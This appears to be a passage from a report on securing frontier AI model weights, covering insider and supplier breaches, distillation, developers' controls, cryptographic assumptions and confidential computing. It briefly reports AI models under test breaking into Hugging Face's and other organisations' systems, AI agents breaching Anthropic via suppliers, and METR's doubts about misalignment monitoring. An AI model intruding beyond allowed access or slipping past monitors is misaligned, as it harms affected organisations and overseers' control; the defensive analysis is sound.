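The second insider case is still before the courts. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on a charge of trying to record private conversations. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the criminal complaint. On 30 September OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a conference-room television. The room had no camera, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed the engineer, who did not have permission to enter the room, near it about six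 times that month. OpenAI then installed a camera, which filmed the engineer going in and checking behind the television.

The engineer has pleaded not guilty. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, dates the installation to around 28 September, so the device may have been in place for only about two days. According to prosecutors, the Saudi government initially paid for one-way tickets home for the engineer's wife and child, and a member of the Saudi military rebooked the tickets after a cancellation. The defence says this man is related to the wife by marriage and that she left because of a visa problem. The complaint gives no purpose for the recordings, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

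OpenAI said it had no indication "at this time" that the engineer had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. A microphone in a meeting room is well suited to stealing ideas but not weights. The soundproofing that some of RAND's experts recommended does not protect against a microphone already inside the room, but a locked door or a camera might.

### Intruders from outside

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds and stores its models, Cade Metz reported in The New York Times in July 2024. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. It did not tell the public, because it had lost no customer data, and it did not tell the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties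 to a foreign government.

A breach of Anthropic in October 2026 also reached internal discussions, but the intruders were taking part in the company's programme for outside security testers. They were from Cathedral, a security start-up whose founders formerly worked for the US Department of Government Efficiency, and they used AI agents. As Chowdhary (2026) explains in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, the agents got in through third-party software for administration, sales and staff management. Cathedral says they reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Neither company has named the software or the flaws.

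Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. The intruders saw some business contacts and basic user account records, but Anthropic says they never reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, Anthropic also disabled the affected software until the suppliers had confirmed a fix.

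Cathedral argues that weaknesses in ordinary office software are enough to endanger the infrastructure of the most advanced companies. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the risk to national security, breaking the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it did. Cathedral replies that it accessed only the minimum data, as good research practice requires.

Cathedral and Anthropic both have something to gain from their version of events. Cathedral sells security tools and is already valued by investors at $1.4 billion, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), while Anthropic has a reputation to protect. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, read the draft report at the newspaper's request and thought the problem was real and significant, and that Anthropic could have managed its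 outside suppliers better.

The facts both sides accept are useful on their own. Anthropic says Cathedral spent days attacking Anthropic's own software without success before trying its suppliers' software, so the "under 12 hours" figure probably doesn't cover the whole operation. The strong defences apparently held, and the agents bypassed them. What they found would also help with further attacks, since a list of salaries helps identify employees who might be bribed or hired away. Nobody has shown whether a thief could have reached the weights from there. Cathedral says it held back, so its failure to reach them is weak evidence that it couldn't have.

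Another reported breach also involved a supplier. In April 2026 Anthropic began investigating a report that somebody had used a supplier's systems to gain unauthorised access to Mythos, a model it had released to a small group of companies for finding software flaws. Anthropic had detected no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Access to a restricted model is much less valuable than its weights because the developer can withdraw the access, though somebody looking for software flaws may need only a few days of access to find them.

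Fireworks, a company that supplies AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October 2026. In the first, criminals took account and billing information and "secrets", the digital credentials that let people and programs log in. In the second, they attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines and used it to run their own program on those machines. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that they stole datasets and other AI-related data. Of all these intrusions, this one came closest to the machines that do the AI work. Fireworks did not say in its notice that the thieves took any model's weights.

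AI systems can also carry out intrusions. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026).

Thieves also stole equipment from data centres in 2026. The memory beside an accelerator loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a stolen GPU is valuable mostly for resale. A storage drive keeps its contents, which may include a checkpoint, but the thief cannot read them if the operator encrypted the drive and kept the key in a separate hardware security module.

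### Copying a model by using it

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, requires a base model and computing power, and the result usually falls short of the original. Encrypting the weights or requiring two people to approve access to them does not prevent distillation, because the answers leave through the gateway with the developer's permission. A developer that sold access to the public could therefore have some of the model's abilities copied even if it had built an SL5 enclave.

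In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long, or about 4 kilobytes of text, the total was fairly small:

- 16 × 10⁶ answers × 4 × 10³ bytes = 6.4 × 10¹⁰ bytes, or 64 gigabytes
- 64 gigabytes ÷ 2 terabytes ≈ 3% of the size of a trillion-parameter model
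- 16 × 10⁶ answers ÷ 24,000 accounts ≈ 670 answers per account

A cap on outgoing data that is high enough for a company to serve millions of customers will not catch this. A simple per-account limit will not catch it either, because many honest customers ask more than 670 questions.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they reply. Developers often hide this reasoning because another model trained on it can learn how to work through a problem as well as what to conclude. In October 2026, researchers at the security company Xint described a flaw in OpenAI's "compaction", a process that condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that the flaw let the researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

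American officials now treat distillation as a security problem. In September 2026, US agencies warned about distillation by six Chinese firms. In a joint report on Chinese AI models that November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee also found that American firms help supply training data for Chinese models, and it recommended penalties for illicit extraction.

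Developers can see the traffic, which gives good reason to believe that large-scale distillation happens. It is harder to know how much of China's progress distillation explains, because a lab that distils also does its own research, and the finished model does not show which contributed more. Part of the House report is classified, and the American developers who supply much of the public evidence compete with the firms they accuse.

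To make their models harder to copy, developers can check customers' identities, look for coordinated accounts and hide more of the models' reasoning. Each of these measures makes the service worse for legitimate users. A company testing a model on thousands of questions before buying it looks a lot like a company copying it. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use avoids the problem but gives up the revenue from selling access to it.

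### What developers say they do

Protection varies a good deal among AI developers. Bengio and colleagues found that some developers commit to guarding their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published some details of their safeguards.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated "ASL-3", the third level of its own safety scale, for Claude Opus 4 and described more than 100 security controls. OpenAI described its security measures in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* in 2024. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends a security level for each kind of dangerous capability but does not list the controls. Google has separately described how it checks software across the company.

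| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint approval | Two people must approve access to weights | Several people must approve access to stored research weights | A second engineer reviews production code |
| Egress controls | Early version of a cap on outgoing bandwidth | Research systems can contact only approved internet addresses | The framework specifies none |
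| Control of software | Staff devices run only approved programs | Several people approve changes to infrastructure | Production systems check that code went through review before they run it |
| Security level | ASL-3, aimed at criminals and most insiders | Its own "High" standard | Recommends RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's abilities |

A developer would want both kinds of egress control in the table, because they fail against different attacks. OpenAI's list of approved addresses restricts where data can go, so it fails if an attacker gains control of an approved destination. Anthropic's cap restricts how much data can leave, so an attacker can get around it by copying slowly. Researchers can run experiments to measure how well a cap works.

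The software controls share a weakness. A list of approved programs blocks unknown programs but allows an approved program that contains a compromised package. None of the controls in the table is as strict as the SL5 draft standard, under which only signed and tested code may run near the weights.

The claimed levels are also difficult to compare. ASL-3 explicitly excludes state programmes that single out Anthropic. It also excludes sophisticated insiders, after a revision made shortly before Anthropic activated it. That puts it close to RAND's SL3 against outsiders but below it against insiders. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research but does not commit to it, saying that its adoption of the framework may depend on whether other developers do the same. No developer claims in these documents to be able to stop a top-priority operation by a leading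 state.

The companies report these safeguards themselves, and outsiders cannot tell whether they cover every route to the weights. A company may require two people to approve access through the main route, for example, but overlook a forgotten backup. The controls also focus on weights, and two-person approval for weight files would not have stopped Ding from copying documents about chips.

Anthropic's models entered real organisations' computer systems during three cybersecurity tests because an outside supplier had left the test environment connected to the internet. In September 2026, the company responded by announcing real-time monitoring, hardened sandboxes (closed environments for testing models) and stricter controls on training, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026).

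An outside review published the following month gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's monitoring. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough and less because of safeguards. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk. Examples that Anthropic showed METR but withheld from the public also led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

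METR was studying the behaviour of models, not how well Anthropic protects its weights from theft. The two subjects overlap where AI agents work inside the network with their own credentials. Monitoring that misses an agent overstepping its instructions may also miss one that a thief has taken over. The review is also a reason for caution about the companies' other descriptions of themselves, because in this case the outsiders who saw more were less reassured.

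### What the public record misses

Copying a model's files leaves the originals in place, so a developer finds out about a theft only if it notices the intrusion or the outgoing data, or if the stolen model turns up somewhere. Criminals might reveal the theft by offering the model for sale, but a state that wanted it for its own research would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

Victims often fail to detect intrusions. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Anthropic told three organisations that its models had entered their systems during tests, and two said they had not detected the activity. Three organisations are too few to estimate a reliable rate, and a frontier developer probably monitors its network more closely than most. But Google, which has one of the best security teams in the world, took more than a year to find Ding's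 first uploads.

Even when AI developers detect a breach or a software flaw, they may not disclose it publicly. The public learned of the 2023 OpenAI breach from a newspaper, fifteen months after staff did. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub paid researchers who found ways to attack their AI agents, but issued no public security advisories. Users of older versions may not know that they are exposed. California's reporting law also excludes thefts of model weights that cause no physical harm to people.

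The absence of publicly known thefts is fairly good evidence against frequent, clumsy theft but poor evidence against a few skilled operations. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers notice 30% of thefts and disclose half of those. Each theft then has a 15% chance of becoming public. If three independent thefts have occurred, the chance that none is public is 0.85³, or about 61%. If developers instead noticed 90% of thefts and disclosed all of those, the chance would fall to 0.1%.

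Failed attempts are even less visible than successful ones. A company gains little by announcing that somebody nearly got in, and doing so might show other attackers where to look. But outsiders could learn from near misses which defences work. Cathedral's intrusion is unusually informative because both sides described it, including the part that failed. In a letter, Khanna asked five developers for data on attempts as well as successes. If they answered in public, outsiders could start to estimate how often people try to steal weights and how far they get.

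## What cryptography guarantees and what it assumes

The public record cannot show how well encryption protects weights, because nobody reports the thefts it prevents. Cryptographers can instead prove that a scheme is secure as long as certain assumptions hold. In 2026, people using AI systems began to undermine some such assumptions, which matters for chips that may depend on one algorithm for ten years.

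### How a security proof works

Most security proofs are reductions. A reduction shows that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as solving a stated problem, for an attacker with stated abilities.

AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time. To encrypt a long file, such as a 2 TB checkpoint, a computer often uses AES in counter mode. It encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to produce a long stream of random-looking bits, then flips each bit of the file where the stream has a 1.

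Cryptographers define the security of encryption through a game. The attacker chooses two files of equal length. A referee tosses a coin to pick one, encrypts it and gives the attacker the result. The attacker then guesses which file was encrypted. A blind guess is right half the time, so the encryption is secure if no attacker can do noticeably better.

Suppose somebody writes a program that wins more often. A cryptographer could use it to tell AES apart from a scrambler that works purely at random, by playing referee and making the stream with an unknown scrambler. If the scrambler is random, the encrypted file is practically pure noise and the program cannot beat a coin toss. If the program keeps winning, the scrambler must be AES. So anyone who can break the encryption can also tell AES from a random scrambler. As a formula:

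chance of a correct guess − ½ ≤ *A* + σ² ÷ 2¹²⁹

*A* is the attacker's best possible advantage in telling AES from a random scrambler, and σ is the number of 16-byte blocks. The last term covers the small difference between a random scrambler, which never gives the same output for two inputs, and true noise. For the checkpoint:

- 2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 16 = 1.25 × 10¹¹ blocks
- (1.25 × 10¹¹)² ÷ 2¹²⁹ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁷

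That is negligible, so the guarantee depends on *A*, which nobody has proved to be small. Cryptographers believe *A* is small because capable people have tried to break AES for more than 25 years without success.

The proof also covers only an attacker who works from encrypted files, not one who reads the key from a server's memory, measures a chip's power use or bribes an administrator.

A scheme with a sound proof can still fail if the implementation is wrong. Suppose the software encrypts the next checkpoint with the same key and restarts the counter at 1. A thief who combines the two encrypted files cancels out the stream and learns which bits changed between the two sets of weights. AES is still secure and the proof is still correct, because it assumes that the counter never repeats under one key. A programmer can fix this bug, but a broken assumption is worse because it weakens every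 correct implementation at once and the only repair is a different algorithm. Neither fix protects files that somebody has already copied.

Cryptographers measure the strength of a scheme in bits. A scheme has *x* bits of security if attacking it takes as much computation as breaking AES with an *x*-bit key, and each extra bit doubles the work (Cook, 2026, *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*). Cryptographers call a scheme "broken" when it turns out to have fewer bits of security than they believed, even if the attack is impractical.

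### One checkpoint, step by step

After writing a 2 TB checkpoint, a training machine generates a random 256-bit data key and encrypts the file with AES. The usual mode, AES-GCM, combines counter mode with a short tag that reveals alterations. The standard limits each message to about 69 GB, so the software must split the file into at least 30 pieces and encrypt each one separately.

To protect the data key, the training machine sends it to a hardware security module, which encrypts ("wraps") it with a master key that never leaves the module in normal use. The machine stores the wrapped key beside the file and erases the original. To load the checkpoint later, a machine sends the wrapped key to the module, which checks the machine's permissions and returns the data key. These modules are far too slow to encrypt terabytes, so the module encrypts only the data key and not the checkpoint. Wrapping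 also makes the master key easier to replace, since the operator has to re-encrypt only the small data keys.

Next, the machine hashes the encrypted file together with the run name and step number, and the module signs the hash. Without the step number, an intruder could replace the checkpoint with an old one that has a valid signature.

If a fire destroys the module, every checkpoint becomes unreadable unless the company has a backup of the master key. Giving one person a full copy would be dangerous, so the company uses a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979 to split the key among five custodians, any three of whom can restore it.

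Shamir's method hides the secret in a polynomial. Suppose the secret is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The module picks two random numbers, here 3 and 5, and forms

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x² (mod 17)

Custodian 1 receives f(1), custodian 2 receives f(2), and so on. The five shares are 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11. The secret is f(0), which no custodian receives.

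Three points determine a quadratic curve, so three custodians can calculate f(0). For custodians 1, 2 and 3, the standard interpolation formula gives

3 × 15 − 3 × 16 + 1 × 10 = 7

Custodians 2, 3 and 4 use different multipliers and get 6 × 16 − 8 × 10 + 3 × 14 = 58, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17.

Two custodians learn nothing about the secret from their shares, because for each possible secret from 0 to 16, exactly one polynomial of this form passes through both shares. All 17 secrets therefore remain equally likely. A real system uses a prime number larger than 2²⁵⁶ instead of 17. The guarantee doesn't assume that any mathematical problem is hard to solve, so no faster computer or better algorithm can weaken it. It does require truly random coefficients. The custodians should also rebuild the key inside a new module, because anyone who had compromised an ordinary laptop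 could copy a key rebuilt there.

| Step | What it stops | What it does not stop | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the file | A thief who copies the disk | A thief who also gets the data key | AES |
| Wrapping the data key | A thief who copies everything in storage | An intruder with permission to request keys | AES and the module's hardware |
| Hashing and signing | Altered or substituted files | Sabotage before signing, or misuse of the signing key | The hash function and signature algorithm |
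| Splitting the master key | Loss of the module, or one or two dishonest custodians | Three custodians working together | Random numbers |

None of these steps protects the weights once a machine has decrypted them for computation. Some processors also encrypt their memory, but researchers have defeated this encryption in the laboratory.

### Computing without decrypting

With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), a machine can compute on encrypted numbers without the decryption key. Given encryptions of *a* and *b*, it can produce encryptions of *a* + *b* and *a* × *b*. Neural networks consist mostly of additions and multiplications, and polynomials can approximate the rest. In principle, a developer could send encrypted weights to a rented cluster, have the cluster run the model, and decrypt only the results.

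Each encrypted number contains a small random error, called noise, which is necessary for security. Every multiplication makes the noise grow. Before it becomes too large for the number to be decrypted correctly, the machine has to run a slow procedure called bootstrapping, which resets the noise to a low level.

Multi-party computation splits data into shares held by several machines. For a weight of 7, one machine might hold 12 and another −5 (real systems use random shares modulo a large number). To add two weights, each machine adds its own shares. Multiplication requires the machines to exchange messages, so a large model generates a lot of network traffic. The weights stay secret unless enough of the machines' operators combine their shares.

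Both techniques work on real language models, but slowly. *PUMA* (Dong et al., 2023) ran the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model across three parties and needed about five minutes to generate one token. A single GPU can generate about 30 tokens per second from an unprotected model of that size, so the slowdown is roughly 10,000-fold, though the comparison is inexact because *PUMA* ran on CPUs. The weights were secret only if all three parties followed the protocol and no two of them colluded. With FHE, *THOR* (Moon et al., 2024) took about ten minutes on one GPU to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, which has only 110 million parameters. *THOR* encrypts the customer's text but leaves the weights readable to the server. Encrypting the weights as well would take more computation.

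Researchers have since made both techniques faster, but not nearly fast enough for frontier training. A 10,000-fold slowdown would stretch a 90-day training run to about 2,500 years, and even a 100-fold slowdown would stretch it to about 25. Training is also harder to encrypt than running a finished model, because the weights change at every step. AI accelerators get much of their speed from low-precision arithmetic, while FHE needs exact arithmetic on very large integers. Developers therefore decrypt the weights and try to protect the machine that processes them. The encrypted methods may suit small, valuable calculations, such as two companies comparing a few statistics about their models without revealing them.

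### What AI has changed so far

HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review in a NIST contest when an AI model helped to weaken it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found with one researcher, in 60 hours and for about $100,000. The attack halves the effective key size. For a version meant to have 128 bits of security, this means 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 machines that each do a billion steps per second:

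- 2⁶⁴ steps ÷ 10¹³ steps per second ≈ 21 days
- 2¹²⁸ steps ÷ 10¹³ steps per second ≈ 10¹⁸ years

HAWK's designers withdrew it from the contest the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026). Nobody had deployed it, so the attack put no working system at risk. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* (2026) reported that the same model also sped up an attack on a version of AES-128 reduced to seven rounds of scrambling. The full AES-128 has ten rounds, and AES-256, which protects the checkpoint in the example, has fourteen.

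The way the attack on HAWK was found matters more than the security HAWK lost. Years of failed attacks by experts are the main reason to trust any cryptographic assumption, and here a model took less than three days to find an attack that experts had missed for two years. This casts less doubt on AES, which has survived far longer and attracted far more attention, but a young scheme now deserves less trust than its age used to suggest.

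RSA is an older public-key system whose security depends on how hard it is to find the two prime factors of a large number. Researchers test it on a published list of challenge numbers. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu factored RSA-260, which has 260 digits, breaking a record that had stood since February 2020, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). Lu has released very few details of the method, as Scientific American noted, so outsiders cannot say how much AI contributed. Steve Weis has since factored the slightly larger RSA-896, which has 896 bits. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity Monday* that Weis used Claude and a low-priority job on 2,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators.

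Both numbers are much smaller than the keys in normal use. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that the 862-bit RSA-260 has about 74 bits of security. NIST rates the common 2,048-bit keys at 112 bits, which makes them about 275 billion (2³⁸) times harder to break. The factorings therefore affect only obsolete keys, but they show that a company with a large cluster and an AI assistant can now match a specialist record. This is a reason to retire any short keys in old equipment.

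The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a more general assumption. It concerns 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle that involves setting *n* true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions. According to the hypothesis, the hardest puzzles take at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose number of steps has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*.

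This does not break AES. An attacker can write the search for an AES key as a 3-SAT problem, but that problem has many thousands of variables, while the key has at most 256 bits. An algorithm that saves time only on very large problems may be much slower than trying every key. Engineers also choose key sizes based on the best known attack on the actual scheme, not on the hypothesis.

The refutation did lead to slightly faster attacks by ordinary computers on structured lattices, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is made up of cryptographers outside the AI companies. Lattices are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and the cryptography relies on problems that involve finding particular points near one another. Structured lattices matter because NIST's two main standards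 for resisting quantum computers, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use them.

On 30 November Anthropic published a new way for a quantum computer to attack these lattices. CIRG found that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still far beyond practical reach. So none of these attacks threatens either standard in practice, though CIRG expects people to improve the new one soon. Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and other results in its work strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

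The new attack gains more from larger values of *n*, the size of each structured component. ML-KEM and ML-DSA fix *n* at 256, while practical FHE schemes often use values in the tens of thousands. This research therefore matters more to anyone who plans to protect weights with FHE for many years than to someone encrypting web traffic.

### The undisclosed discovery

Two days later, on 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies issued a more serious warning that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and did not name the systems. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's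 lattice research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

Outsiders have tried to work out the rest from the NSA's advice. Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, suspects in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the weakness is in 256-bit elliptic curves. Elliptic-curve cryptography does the same jobs as RSA with much shorter keys, and its most common version, P-256, helps secure much of the web. Valsorda noticed that the NSA's list of algorithms to look for includes P-256 and similar curves but not RSA. The advice even allows 2,048-bit RSA where old equipment needs it. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, also finds this odd, because experts had rated P-256 as stronger than 2,048-bit RSA.

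Other evidence points the same way but is not conclusive. On 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for websites' keys) that use P-256. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that somebody had broken P-256. However, the NSA's approved list has excluded P-256 since 2015, as the cryptographer Adam Back pointed out (Martin, 2026, *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*), so Google may simply be following the NSA. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advises people to assume that the discovery also affects RSA (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*).

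The most specific rumour, which Cook repeats without confirming, is that an *N*-bit curve has *N*/3 bits of security instead of *N*/2. P-256 would then have about 85 bits instead of 128. Cook estimates that breaking one key would cost around $100 million, but that it could cost anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion. The larger curve P-384 would still have 128 bits.

We can safely conclude that some cryptography in use has become weaker, because two governments have confirmed it. It seems likely to be P-256, but that is still an inference, and the price of an attack is a rough estimate based on a rumour. In RAND's terms, a $100 million attack is beyond the budget of an OC4 operation but comfortably within that of an OC5 operation. No criminal would spend that much to impersonate an ordinary website, but a state might well spend it to obtain a key that signs the firmware for every accelerator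 of a particular type.

The discovery probably does not affect the encryption of the stored checkpoint, because AES is not a public-key system. It may affect the checkpoint's signature and the connections that carry checkpoints between sites. Attestation also relies on public-key signatures. AMD's server processors sign their statements with P-384, but Intel designed its format around P-256. If somebody could calculate a processor's signing key, a verifier might release the weights to a machine that only appears to be secure.

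### Moving to new algorithms

Post-quantum cryptography means public-key algorithms that run on ordinary computers and should resist attacks by quantum ones. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic curves, so governments already had plans to replace both before December's warning. Nobody has built such a machine, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it if one becomes available. The threat is less serious for model weights than for state secrets because a model may be obsolete in a few years. It is more serious for training methods than for weights because the methods can stay useful for longer.

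Key agreement is being switched first for this reason, and Whitehouse told reporters that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. The most widely available method is a hybrid that combines ML-KEM with an elliptic curve and stays secure as long as either part does. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) recommends this hybrid to website operators. A data-centre operator can adopt it through a software update on most equipment.

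Signatures are harder to replace. A verifier that still accepts the old algorithm also accepts forgeries made by breaking it, so the replacement does not help until every verifier has dropped the old one. Hurst (2026) calculated in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that about one in four unexpired web certificates comes from an authority that uses P-256. Most of those certificates will expire before Chrome's deadline, and websites can renew them automatically, an option that hardware does not have.

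Official deadlines for adopting quantum-resistant cryptography are getting closer, though reports of them differ. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that new equipment for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and that an executive order moved the deadline for all federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin write that the order kept 2035 as the final date and set earlier ones only for the most important systems, which must change their key agreement by 2030 and their signatures by 2031. Their account fits better with *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a NIST report by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), which describes the order as prioritising the most sensitive systems. The British government wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030.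 None of these rules applies to a private AI developer unless it sells to the government.

NIST (2026) remains confident in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and plans to retire older algorithms earlier than scheduled. But its non-lattice backup for ML-KEM is unfinished (Bureaucracy Times, *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built*, 2026). If somebody found a practical attack on structured lattices next year, operators would have no finished standard to move to for key agreement.

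CIRG therefore recommends using hybrids, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and building systems in which operators can quickly replace any one algorithm. It also recommends that AI companies publish their failed attacks. This seems especially useful now, because a record of what strong models tried against ML-KEM, and for how long, would partly restore the kind of evidence that HAWK's fall called into question.

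### Keys fixed in chips

An operator can take an afternoon to replace the algorithm that signs checkpoints, but usually cannot replace the one built into an accelerator's root of trust. The chip verifies firmware with a public key. Anyone who breaks the algorithm can calculate the matching private key and sign firmware that every such chip accepts. An update cannot repair this, because the chip would check it with the broken algorithm, and an attacker's update would pass the same check.

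Older security hardware already has this problem. Many servers contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a small chip that stores keys and proves the machine's identity. According to Garrett, most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. Whether operators need to stop using them depends on the cost of breaking P-256, which Garrett does not know. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from a TPM costs at most tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a P-256 key in a TPM is probably still safer than a stronger key stored on a disk.

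That argument works for a key that identifies one machine, but not for a key shared by a million accelerators, because an attacker who obtains it once can attack all of them. It also fails for chips that enforce an AI agreement, because the attacker might be a government that owns the chips and has ten years to find a way to forge the regulator's signature. The NSA warns that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could force owners to replace the hardware later.

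A manufacturer can prepare for a broken signature algorithm by building in two algorithms with different mathematical foundations and requiring both signatures on every update, so that an attacker has to break both. The chip also needs a way to add a new algorithm and to retire an old one permanently, for example by blowing a fuse. Otherwise an attacker can choose the old algorithm. Supporting multiple algorithms and these changes adds code to the part of the chip that most needs to be simple, and a bug there may be as hard to fix as a broken algorithm.

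Hash-based signatures reduce the need for such changes because they depend only on a hash function, which secure boot needs anyway. The simplest version, which Leslie Lamport invented in the 1970s, works like this:

1. The signer generates 256 pairs of random 32-byte secrets and publishes the hash of each secret.
2. To sign a message, the signer computes its 256-bit hash. For each bit, the signer reveals the first secret of the matching pair if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1.
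3. The verifier hashes the 256 revealed secrets and compares them with the published hashes.

To sign a different message, a forger would have to reverse the hash function to find at least one secret that the signer has not revealed. Quantum computers speed up this search, but a 256-bit hash still leaves about 128 bits of security.

Each set of secrets can safely sign only one message, because a second signature reveals more secrets, which a forger can combine to sign a different message. Practical schemes therefore combine many sets in a tree. They hash the public keys in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, until only one 32-byte value is left. The manufacturer fixes that value in the chip. A tree with 20 levels allows about a million signatures, far more than a chip's firmware needs in ten years.

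NIST has standardised two such schemes, LMS and XMSS, and the NSA recommends them for signing firmware. The signer must keep an exact record of which sets of secrets it has used. If it restores an old backup and uses a set twice, an attacker may be able to forge a signature. NIST therefore forbids exporting the private key from the hardware module, which rules out the 3-of-5 backup described above. A manufacturer can instead give several modules their own branches of the tree, so that it can still sign updates if it loses one module.

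A third standard, SLH-DSA, needs no such record, but its signatures are about 8 to 50 kilobytes long, compared with 64 bytes for P-256. Signatures this large would be a nuisance for a web server that signs thousands of times per second, but they hardly matter for an accelerator that checks a few each time it starts.

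## Laboratory attacks on confidential computing hardware

Computing on encrypted weights is far too slow for frontier models, so developers who rent machines rely on confidential computing to keep the machines' operator from reading the decrypted weights. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat this protection using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The risk to a developer depends mostly on who controls the building where the servers are kept.

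### From switching on to loading the weights

Suppose a developer wants to run its model on a rented server with Nvidia GPUs. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, and Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the main steps:

1. The server's operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU blocks access to its memory until its firmware has erased whatever the last customer left there. A firewall in the GPU then keeps the host out.
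2. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the server's processor encrypts and isolates. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The host can stop this virtual machine but should be unable to read it.
3. Nvidia's driver in the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a session key through a public-key exchange, so that an eavesdropper on the link cannot learn it.
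4. A verifier sends the GPU a random number of at least 128 bits. The GPU returns the number with hashes of its firmware and settings, and signs them with an attestation key that it generates at each full reset. An identity key burned into the chip at the factory vouches for the attestation key, and Nvidia vouches for the identity key. The verifier checks this chain, checks that Nvidia has not revoked any part of it, and compares the hashes with Nvidia's reference values.
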